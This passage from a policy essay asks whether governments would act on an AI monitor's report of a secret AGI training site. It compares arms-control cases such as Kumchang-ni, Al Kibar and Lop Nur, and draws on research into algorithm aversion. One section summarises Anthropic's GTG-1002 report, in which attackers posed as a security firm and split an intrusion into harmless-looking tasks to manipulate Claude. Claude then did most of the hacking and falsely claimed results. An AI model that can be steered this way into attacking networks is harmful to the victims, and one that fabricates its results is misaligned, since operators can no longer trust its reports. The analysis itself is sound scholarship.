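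A single member may also take Protective Actions without asking the Council first, if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project and its action is necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should try other measures before acting, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Leaving the agreement does not protect the accused state, because withdrawal takes twelve months' notice, requires the state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and leaves it open to Protective Actions.

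Much therefore depends on what counts as credible evidence, a term missing from the draft's list of definitions. A government that wanted to act quickly could argue that a refusal plus the monitor's 90 per cent was credible enough. Someone who believes only what can be checked would answer that a refusal shows that the host does not want visitors, and that most military sites do not want them either.

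### How British officials treated intelligence from AI

The draft describes what governments would be allowed to do. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of how officials would behave. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, carried it out between June 2023 and January 2024. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion of an imaginary crisis, with 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies.

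The crisis concerned election security. The officials received assessments based on the output of a fictional but technically plausible machine-learning classifier. Senior officials are normally expected to take an assessment's confidence rating at face value, but in the exercise they examined the AI's output much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. Everyone was uncomfortable with uninterpretable models and asked for confirmation from sources that people could interpret. A minority wanted to know how the system had performed before, how its developers had trained it and who had tested it. The officials with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left some of the others out. One participant admitted to not understanding AI well enough to decide anything with confidence.

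The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. They thought its output was useful for starting an investigation and deciding where to look next, but did not justify high-stakes action by itself. They trusted it more when intelligence from interpretable sources, produced without AI, supported the same conclusion. This is close to the behaviour the view predicts.

Nobody asked these officials about secret data centres, so applying the result to the depot is an inference. Officials like these would probably let the monitor direct them to the building on the strength of an event, such as the delivery of forty crates. They would probably want human sources before accepting its claims about a motive, such as whether the government was seeking AGI, or about what the minister knew.

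Hughes and colleagues also recommend a way to convey uncertainty to senior officials. Analysts would reduce several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to the model's accuracy and its past consistency. They would then combine these two into one rating of statistical confidence, which would help them choose among the usual words for likelihood and confidence. The method suits a system that reads thousands of documents a day and makes mistakes that people can count. But the AI monitor's score for past consistency would have to come from tests, which makes outside corroboration even more important.

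The exercise had only sixteen participants, who knew that researchers were watching, and nothing real depended on their choices. The researchers also excluded two subjects that would matter a lot here: AI-based intelligence from allies and an adversary's attempts to tamper with the system. British officials would probably demand more reassurance about a foreign or shared monitor than they did about a classifier notionally used by their own side.

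The findings are also getting old. The exercise took place in January 2024, about fourteen months after ChatGPT's public release. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became part of daily life, and recommended formal accreditation of AI systems and short expert briefings before important decisions. Nearly three years later, officials who use AI every day may accept its reports more readily. If so, the caution in the exercise came partly from unfamiliarity with AI, and it would be unwise to count on the same caution in a future crisis.

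### Kumchang-ni: the tunnels were empty

In the late 1990s the United States suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ni. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme under the 1994 Agreed Framework, and building another reactor of the same type would have broken the deal. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the suspicion began with 1989 satellite photographs of pipelines and tunnels. It grew when the United States learned that the military construction crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was also working at this site. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and the nearby dams and pipeline could have been part of its cooling system.

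The story reached the press in August 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that American intelligence analysts believed about 15,000 people were building either a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium, and that the work would take another two to six years. National security officials had not reached a conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' web page *Kumchangni* records a much stronger claim by the South Korean opposition politician Kim Deog-ryong, who said the site would soon yield enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He cited the presence of elite engineers, the electric wiring and the dam as proof.

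Quinones, in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, took the opposite side. He had visited the country many times and knew that North Koreans put all sorts of things underground. He thought that members of the American intelligence community had leaked the story to influence policy, and he urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing any conclusion.

The United States bargained for months to get access to the site. NTI reports that North Korean officials first described it as a food store and asked for $300 million to let the Americans see it. The two governments reached a deal on 16 March 1999. According to the joint statement quoted by the Acronym Institute, North Korea promised "satisfactory access" and further visits to remove concerns about the site's later use, while the United States promised a step towards better political and economic relations. North Korea later received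 600,000 tons of food, worth about as much as the fee it had asked for. The Arms Control Association notes that Washington insisted the food was purely humanitarian. The United States also provided a pilot programme to help North Korea grow potatoes.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account of the visit. Fourteen Americans, including technical experts, arrived in May 1999. After the local official in charge gave them a tour, they spent two days underground, crossing the tunnels repeatedly according to their own plan. They measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and photographed the agreed buildings above ground. Most of the tunnels were still bare rock. The team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or that the North Koreans were hiding any part of the complex.

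A month later the State Department announced that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present". According to the FAS page, this was because the tunnels contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or unfinished, and their size and layout made them unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. With substantial changes, however, the space could hold a nuclear facility in future. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the same empty tunnels, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Text* (2000).

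This case strongly supports the view. American analysts had a plausible theory and several pieces of evidence, but their government publicly dropped the charge after its own experts had walked through the mountain. It did so even though the result was awkward. According to the Acronym Institute, North Korea's state news agency boasted that the visit had put the United States in "an embarrassing position".

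The inspectors found no reactor, but that did not explain why anyone had dug such enormous tunnels. NTI cites a defector who said that the complex ventilated exhaust fumes from a secret uranium mill some 30 kilometres away, but this claim rests on his testimony alone, which reached South Korea through a Chinese debriefing. Albright and Faragasso (2026), in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, list an outdoor site for testing nuclear-weapon explosives that is also called Kumchang-ni, but the shared name does not show that the site was connected to the tunnels.

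An AI site would be harder to clear in this way. Turning bare tunnels into a nuclear plant takes years and a lot of concrete, so an annual visit was a reasonable precaution. A hall that already has power and cooling could receive servers within weeks. If inspectors found no servers at the cold-storage depot, they would have cleared it only for that day, and governments would have to keep watching the loading bay.

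### Al Kibar: sure about the reactor, unsure about its purpose

In spring 2007 Israel showed the Bush administration photographs from inside a building near Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. American satellites had already recorded the building, but from above it looked like a large box. Israel's photographs showed what looked like the core of a reactor under construction, which strongly resembled the one at Yongbyon. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb the building.

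American intelligence agencies examined the evidence themselves and reached three separate judgements. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor, medium confidence that North Koreans had built it, and only low confidence that it belonged to a nuclear weapons programme. They could think of no other use for the reactor, but they had not found the plutonium extraction plant or the warhead work that a weapons programme needs.

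Bush wrote in his memoirs that he would not attack another country unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons programme. He proposed to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it, while keeping military force as an option. Olmert disagreed, and on 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed the building. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared away the wreckage and built a new structure on the site.

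The United States published its case in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. IAEA inspectors visited the site that June and took samples, and laboratories found particles of chemically processed uranium in them. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs, an explanation the agency considered unlikely, and refused to let the inspectors return. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month its board voted by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against, and the Council took no action.

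The agencies' split judgement resembles the problem with the depot. They were sure about the building but unsure about the plan behind it, which the president said was what he needed to know. Israel accepted much the same facts about the building but did not think it could safely wait for proof of the rest. Checking brought the two governments close to agreement about what was in the desert, but they still disagreed about what to do because they had different ideas of how much danger they were in.

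The case also shows that a late inspection can still recover a lot. The IAEA reached its conclusion four years after Syria had buried the evidence, with the help of old satellite images and microscopic traces of uranium. Computing leaves no such residue, so inspectors who arrived months after somebody bombed or emptied the depot could not take a swab and learn that a model had been trained there. They might find oversized cables and cooling units, but the model itself might be on a disk in another country.

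Israel and the United States kept their evidence from the IAEA until after the strike, and the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that this made its task much harder. A monitor that informed several governments and an inspectorate on the same day would avoid that delay, but it would also give each government the chance to strike first or to warn the accused.

### What the host gives away

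An innocent state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. States need enough openness to see whether a rival is keeping its word, but the same openness can reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when satellites cannot show whether a state is complying and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

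Daley adds a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognise, so a rival can count them from space. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. An AI data centre falls somewhere in between. It needs a lot of power and many rare chips, but the same chips may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day. Inspectors who examined the chips, network and workload to check a training limit could also learn how quickly the state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings serve its military.

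This makes a refusal hard to interpret. The depot's owners might keep inspectors out because they were training a forbidden model, or because the building housed the intelligence service's computers. The second reason would not be lawful under the draft agreement if the computers exceeded sixteen H100s, but a government might still prefer being accused of a violation to letting a rival inspect the building.

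Daley argues that technology that lets states learn more from a distance can make agreement harder. Software that spots a forbidden training run in a stream of power readings can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. The host has to consider what a rival could infer today and what it could extract from the stored data with later AI systems, so it supplies less data. The rival is then less certain that the host is complying, and its domestic critics point to the uncertainty. It asks for more access, which makes the host even more afraid of spying.

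An AI monitor would be unusually prone to this loop, because its promised advantage is combining customs records, satellite images, messages and hiring data. The better it did this, the more an innocent state would have to fear. States might then withhold the records that governments need to check the monitor's claims.

There is also no technical answer to how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley observes that neither came from a seismologist. The governments also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that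 year did not ban underground tests.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification for the general point that instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide which limits are acceptable, and some exploit honest doubts. For example, a tester could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and said any chance of cheating was too much. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. A dispute over AI could go the same way. No known method reliably finds every very small cluster, so someone who dislikes an agreement can always describe one that would escape detection.

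The claim that governments would believe what they can check therefore needs a qualification, because they would first have to decide what counts as a check. A government that did not want to believe the monitor could keep raising the standard. Evidence from the depot would make that harder, since it is much easier to dispute a pattern of power use than the presence of five thousand chips in a hall.

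### Ways to show less

The traditional way to protect secrets during an inspection is managed access, which lets inspectors investigate one question while the host shields everything unrelated. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

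This would work well for the chips at the depot. The host could switch off the screens and cover the cable labels while inspectors opened the racks, counted the processors and copied their serial numbers. If the numbers matched the chips that the dealer could not produce, any government with the manufacturer's records could repeat the comparison. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the software, but they would learn that the computers exist, and at a secret military site that fact may be what the host wants to protect.

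The rule about logging off computers would be useless for the training claim, since the computers hold the evidence. Inspectors would need a record of what the chips had run, with everything else taken out. Daley calls this requirement filterability. The channel that carries the data should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the host should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see is not enough. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing why, could in principle show that a run stayed below a limit while revealing very little about the model.

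Nobody has shown that this would work on a large scale. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could resist a determined state. Filters on the official channel would not stop a rival's intelligence service from combining the filtered answers with its own satellite pictures. Filtered data can reassure others only about declared data centres. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden ones in person, with a list of serial numbers.

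Speed matters as well. Daley warns that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning. At Kumchang-ni, nine months passed between the newspaper reports and the visit, and the IAEA reached its conclusion about Al Kibar nearly three years after its first visit. Even the draft agreement's 24 hours begin only once the Council has agreed. A government that waits for a finding it can repeat may not get one until after the project has succeeded.

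Rival states could save some of that time by settling the technical questions in advance. Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, in which engineers measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. But if both had watched the same inspectors search for the same hidden chips, they could at least start an argument over three inspections or seven from the same miss rate.

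## The view that governments would dismiss the accusation

People who expect dismissal doubt that the discussion would ever get as far as a miss rate. They think most governments would set the monitor's report aside, or claim in public that they had, whatever it contained. A government could have any of four separate reasons for doing so:

- The monitor serves the interests of its owner.
- Nobody can follow how it reached its conclusion.
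- The accuser will not reveal the sources behind the report.
- Believing the report would oblige the government to do something costly.

Evidence that a government could check for itself would weaken the objections about ownership, reasoning and secrecy. It would not reduce the difficulties that believing the accusation would create for the government, and might add to them, because a convincing report is harder to ignore openly.

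### Suspicion of the owner

Accused governments often respond by describing the accuser's motives. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, does this with American claims about Chinese AI. It begins with a Wired report that the non-profit Build American AI was offering influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI as a threat. The group has links to a political fund whose donors include a co-founder of OpenAI. The article then treats American intelligence assessments, congressional hearings and a government evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as part of the same campaign, which it calls "threat inflation".

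The article hardly discusses whether the American claims are true. It argues that American companies and officials benefit from the fear, through lighter regulation at home and export controls against China. The Commerce Ministry made a similar complaint on 1 December, when it said Washington was "smearing" China's business environment.

A report about the depot would probably get the same treatment. The accused government would ask which company had trained the monitor, who had paid for it and whose competitors would suffer from sanctions. These would be fair questions, but the answers would not show whether there were chips in the building, because a state has as much reason to publicise a rival's real violation as to invent one.

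Friendly governments can be suspicious too. In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé wrote that evidence of a violation must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts (2001) argued in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that many allies no longer saw American evidence that way. The Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Critics also doubted the Clinton administration's claim that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan had been involved in weapons work. American claims about Iraq then did further damage. Chayes (2006) recalls the American government's embarrassment over trucks it had presented to the Security Council as mobile weapons laboratories.

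### A faint signal at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said that China had hidden its explosions by decoupling, which means muffling them in underground cavities. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2019 it had said only that China "probably" carried out nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

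The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization watches for such explosions. On the day of the speech, CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 that looked like a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding. It also said that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

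China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, relied on the first part. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), he said the statement "fully demonstrates" that the American charge was groundless. The statement does not support that conclusion, because a network that may miss explosions below 500 tonnes cannot rule out a small one. The ambassador also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. The timing gave this accusation some basis. President Trump had announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement immediately before describing the alleged Chinese tests.

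The United States released more evidence on 17 February. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time from Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site, about 450 miles away. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. Yeaw would not say whether the government had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

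ThePrint reports that the station belongs to the CTBTO's network. In a second statement the same day, the CTBTO confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart. The coordinates it gave are about sixty kilometres from each other. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said it could not confidently identify their cause from this data alone.

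The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR independently found the 9:18 signal. It noted that the compressional waves, which push and pull the rock in the direction they travel, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but some earthquakes show it too, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that an ordinary underground explosion with this signal would have yielded perhaps tens of tons. If the explosion took place in a large enough cavity, the yield could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

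How much a cavity muffles an explosion depends on the rock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that the largest recorded reduction in salt was by a factor of 70 and estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock. An explosion that looked like ten tons could therefore have been 200 to 400 tons in granite, or up to 700 tons in salt. The sources also disagree about the local geology. Liang says that China's earlier tests took place in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (2026), consider the area suitable for decoupling because the site is built into a salt lake.

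Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call the images inconclusive, because China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in this tunnel without leaving a mark that a satellite could see.

An inspection might have helped, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. If it were in force, 30 votes in its 51-member council would be enough to send inspectors, so China could not have blocked them alone, whereas it could do so under the draft AI agreement from Scher and colleagues. Inspectors who arrived in 2026 would still have been late, because the most useful radioactive gases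 from an underground test decay within months.

China dismissed the charge entirely, but the independent experts neither accepted nor rejected it. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Brumfiel that he took it seriously, partly because China had been so active at the site. The experts were cautious more because the signal was weak than because of the Americans' motives. A covert AGI project near the limits of detection could lead to the same stalemate, in which the accuser is certain, the accused indignantly denies the charge, and everyone else waits for evidence that never comes.

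The case also shows that an international monitor can damage its standing by promising too much. In October 2025, the CTBTO declared that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). By April 2026 its head, Robert Floyd, was telling reporters that the organisation was "way less confident" about explosions below 500 tonnes, according to Rudaw. The owners of an AI monitor would be wise to publish the size of the smallest cluster it can reliably find before anyone accuses a state of hiding a smaller one.

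### Reasoning that nobody can follow

A government might reject the report simply because a machine wrote it. The best-known experiments on such algorithm aversion are by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In five studies, they asked people to make predictions from real data, such as how well MBA students would do or how many airline passengers would depart from each American state. Participants first saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, and then chose whose forecasts to rely on. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

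Later experiments show that this is not a general dislike of machines. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had generally not watched the algorithm fail. In a preregistered online experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants judged answers to economic questions with varying information about who or what had written them. They did not systematically prefer human answers.

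People also seem to avoid an algorithm much more after a blatant error than after an equally large error that is hard to spot, and they react to a person's blatant errors in much the same way. Governments might therefore ignore a monitor for years if it had once reported AGI training at what was really a fish warehouse, even if its overall record was better than human analysts'.

*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025) reports that people judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's when they believed that humans normally made the decision. The difference shrank or disappeared when they believed that algorithms normally made it. No government is used to receiving accusations of treaty violations from a machine, so governments would judge the first one by the harsher standard.

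Intelligence analysts may be harder to convince than the public. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that experts are often more averse than other people to algorithms in their own field. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This may reflect confidence in their own judgement more than dislike of machines.

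Explanations from the monitor may do less than one would hope to keep governments from dismissing its accusation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes a partial replication of another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people became more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. The replication confirmed that effect. Showing people how the model reached its predictions had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

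Letting governments adjust the monitor's figure would be a poor way to win their trust, because they would become more comfortable with the monitor but disagree more about the depot. An ally of the accused state could lower the 90 per cent to 40, and a rival could raise it to 99.

In all these experiments, the stakes were low and participants could soon learn whether the predictions were accurate. A government judging an accusation of a secret AGI project might wait years to learn whether it was true. The exercise that Hughes and colleagues ran with British officials is a closer comparison. Those officials were uneasy about uninterpretable AI but still wanted its output as a lead. If the monitor's reasoning were opaque, governments would probably delay punishment but still send a satellite over the depot.

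### Sources that the accuser will not show

If the best evidence about the depot is the intercepted message to the minister, a government that withholds it to protect its source is asking others to take its word.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) study this problem in nuclear intelligence. They argue that states often want to reveal other countries' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. An international organisation can help if it can analyse the secret material and act on it without sharing it further. Using new data on disclosures, Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it became better at protecting what it received, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

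Under this solution, states that supply the intelligence gain influence over the organisation, and the secrecy conflicts with its commitment to openness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise considers sharing intelligence risky for both the agencies and the inspectors, but critical to verification. Bad intelligence can harm the inspectors as much as a leak can. After someone gave the Associated Press a graph said to come from Iranian nuclear weapons research, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) warned that the IAEA's credibility would suffer seriously if it did not vet such data rigorously and handle it carefully.

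The owner of an AI monitor would also have to protect the monitor's method. A government that exposes a human source loses that source, but if it published the exact pattern of power use that gave the depot away, every other hidden site could disguise that pattern. The owner might therefore refuse to explain a report whether it was correct or false, and a foreign government would find it hard to tell which it was.

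### The warnings about Ukraine

The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine show that openness does not always solve the problem. In early December 2021, American officials told the press that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. Over the next weeks, the United States and Britain declassified a series of claims, including alleged plans to stage a pretext for war and to install a friendly government in Kyiv. Commercial satellite pictures showed the troops, so anyone could check that claim. Russian officials denied any plan to invade and called the warnings hysteria.

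The claims about Russian plans were harder to check. On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price said that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack using actors and corpses. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked to see the evidence, Price answered that he had just delivered it, meaning his own statement. Lee replied that he remembered the claims about weapons in Iraq.

Several allies also had doubts. Britain shared the American view, but France and Germany did not expect a full invasion. President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic in Ukraine. After the war began, the head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, said French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously expensive and thought that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning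 of the invasion and had to leave by road. European officials later named Iraq as one reason for their scepticism. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had anticipated such doubts at the Security Council a week before the attack. He acknowledged earlier intelligence failures and said that he had come to prevent a war.

Iraq was only part of the explanation. The French saw the same army on the border but disagreed about what President Putin would do with it. They reasonably argued that an invasion would be enormously expensive, as it turned out to be, but they overestimated how much that would deter him. Similarly, a government could accept that the depot contained five thousand chips and still argue that no sensible leader would risk sanctions for one training run, which photographs of the racks would not disprove.

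The warnings did not stop the invasion, but they gave governments time to prepare sanctions and made Russia's planned excuses harder to believe. On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. By then the attack had shown that the warnings were correct. A covert AGI project might produce no such public event until its owner began to use the system.

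### Anthropic and GTG-1002

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made a more comparable accusation in November 2025. It said it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, and that it had "high confidence" the group worked for the Chinese state. According to the company, the group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world and had broken into a small number of them.

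According to Anthropic's report, the campaign's operators persuaded Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while humans stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

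Anthropic's report contained little that an outsider could check. It did not name the victims or explain why Anthropic blamed the Chinese state. It also left out the technical traces, such as server addresses and samples of malicious code, that security companies usually publish to help others look for the same intruder. Several security researchers complained about this, and some doubted that Claude could do so much for attackers when they often found it unreliable themselves. Anthropic also had to correct its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

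Other critics attacked the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that it was frightening people to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Beijing could easily question those motives too, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its services two months earlier and supported strict controls on chip exports to China. The Chinese government rejected the accusation, but the US House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify before the end of the month.

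Anthropic could probably see far more than it published, because the attackers had used its own service and left records there. A monitor's owner would be in a similar position, holding the logs while everyone else read a summary. Doubts were strongest about the claims for which Anthropic gave no reasons, especially its claim about who had ordered the campaign. If the depot report named a government without evidence that outsiders could examine, it would raise the same doubts. It would be safer to publish the chips' serial numbers first and say nothing about the minister until someone had questioned a witness.

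The comparison is limited because Anthropic was a private company accusing customers it had already banned, and no treaty obliged anyone to respond. A monitor created by an agreement would at least have a recognised procedure behind it. But the case shows that even a company with direct access to the evidence can fail to convince specialists who have no national interest in rejecting its accusation.

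### When believing has a price

Iklé's main concern was what governments would do about a violation once they knew of it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and "After Detection—What?" (1961), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. A state might escape those consequences even after everyone knew what it had done.

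Iklé considered the possible consequences for the violator. World opinion could turn against it, but he expected little from this because the public soon forgets. The injured country could impose political and economic sanctions, but it might hesitate for the sake of "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". It could also rebuild the weapons it had given up under the agreement, but that would only put both sides back where they started. A cheat would then have little to lose, a position Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that the injured country had to threaten something worse, such as a larger arms build-up, and be visibly willing to accept the burden and danger itself.

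Restoring the earlier balance would be especially unattractive after a breach of an AI agreement. If the depot had produced a dangerous model, the obvious way for another state to catch up would be to train its own, which would defeat the agreement's purpose of stopping anyone from building such systems. A government that understood this might prefer not to find out about the depot.

Roberts thought other governments would find it easier to dispute American evidence than to join in punishment. He also noticed that states cared less about distant violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Middle Eastern states cared little about North Korea's violations, and East Asian states cared little about Iraq's. Covert AGI work might worry distant countries more, because software can cross borders in seconds. But a government that sees AGI mainly as a commercial prize may feel no more threatened by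 it than by ordinary foreign competition.

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been critical of arms control, claims that Washington itself is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. One of the paper's cases is the Krasnoyarsk radar, which American satellites discovered in 1983 far inside the Soviet Union, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade radars of its type. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation but stayed in the treaty and kept negotiating. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites and admitted the violation only in 1989. For several years, the American government believed its evidence but judged that leaving the treaty would do more harm than the radar did.

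Governments sometimes go further and conceal a rival's violation. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) explains this with a model of three states. The first secretly breaks a rule, and the second, an enforcer, discovers it. The third does not know about the violation and is still deciding whether to obey the rule itself. The enforcer then chooses whether to reveal the violation.

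An enforcer benefits from publicising a violation if it has enough leverage to make the violator comply. Without that leverage, publicity leaves the original violation in place and may cause another. A state that did not know about the violation may learn that cheating is common and conclude that joining in would bring it little disgrace, or it may discover that a dangerous neighbour is arming and decide to arm as well. An enforcer that would rather live with one violation than two therefore keeps quiet. Carnegie and Carson found in declassified American documents that US leaders did obscure nuclear violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and would lead other states to break the rules. Otherwise, they tended to share what they knew to reassure others or organise punishment.

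The same logic could apply to the depot. A government that could not stop the training run might fear that announcing it would persuade ten other countries to start their own. That would give it a reason to call the building a cold store even if it had seen the chips. A monitor that reported to several governments at once would make silence difficult, but those governments could still say the machine had made a mistake, a convenient excuse while the monitor had no record of success.

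This is the most serious reason for dismissal because better sensors cannot remove it. Governments could weaken it by agreeing on limited responses in advance. If the first step after a credible report were an inspection or a pause in chip deliveries, a government could accept the evidence without committing to a military strike.

### The countries that still have to decide

A good reply to the whole view is that the accused state's opinion matters less than it seems. The accused government may already know what is in the depot. It will probably deny the charge whether it is guilty or innocent, so other states learn very little from its denial. They would learn much more from an offer to open the building the next morning. The accuser mainly needs to persuade undecided states, because they can join sanctions, supply missing records or vote for an inspection.

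Many governments cannot check the accusation themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that many countries have to rely on the organisations that implement arms control treaties, and that these organisations vary greatly in ability. It also separates monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether a state is complying. A small country could accept an international body's data on the depot and still make that judgement itself.

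The CTBTO's data on Lop Nur gave undecided governments evidence beyond the claims of American and Chinese officials, but it did not settle the question.

For AI, a few undecided states would matter much more than the rest. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they use. If these governments believed the report, they could restrict supplies to the accused state without waiting for it to confess. They could also search their own companies' sales records for the depot's chips, and so depend less on the monitor.

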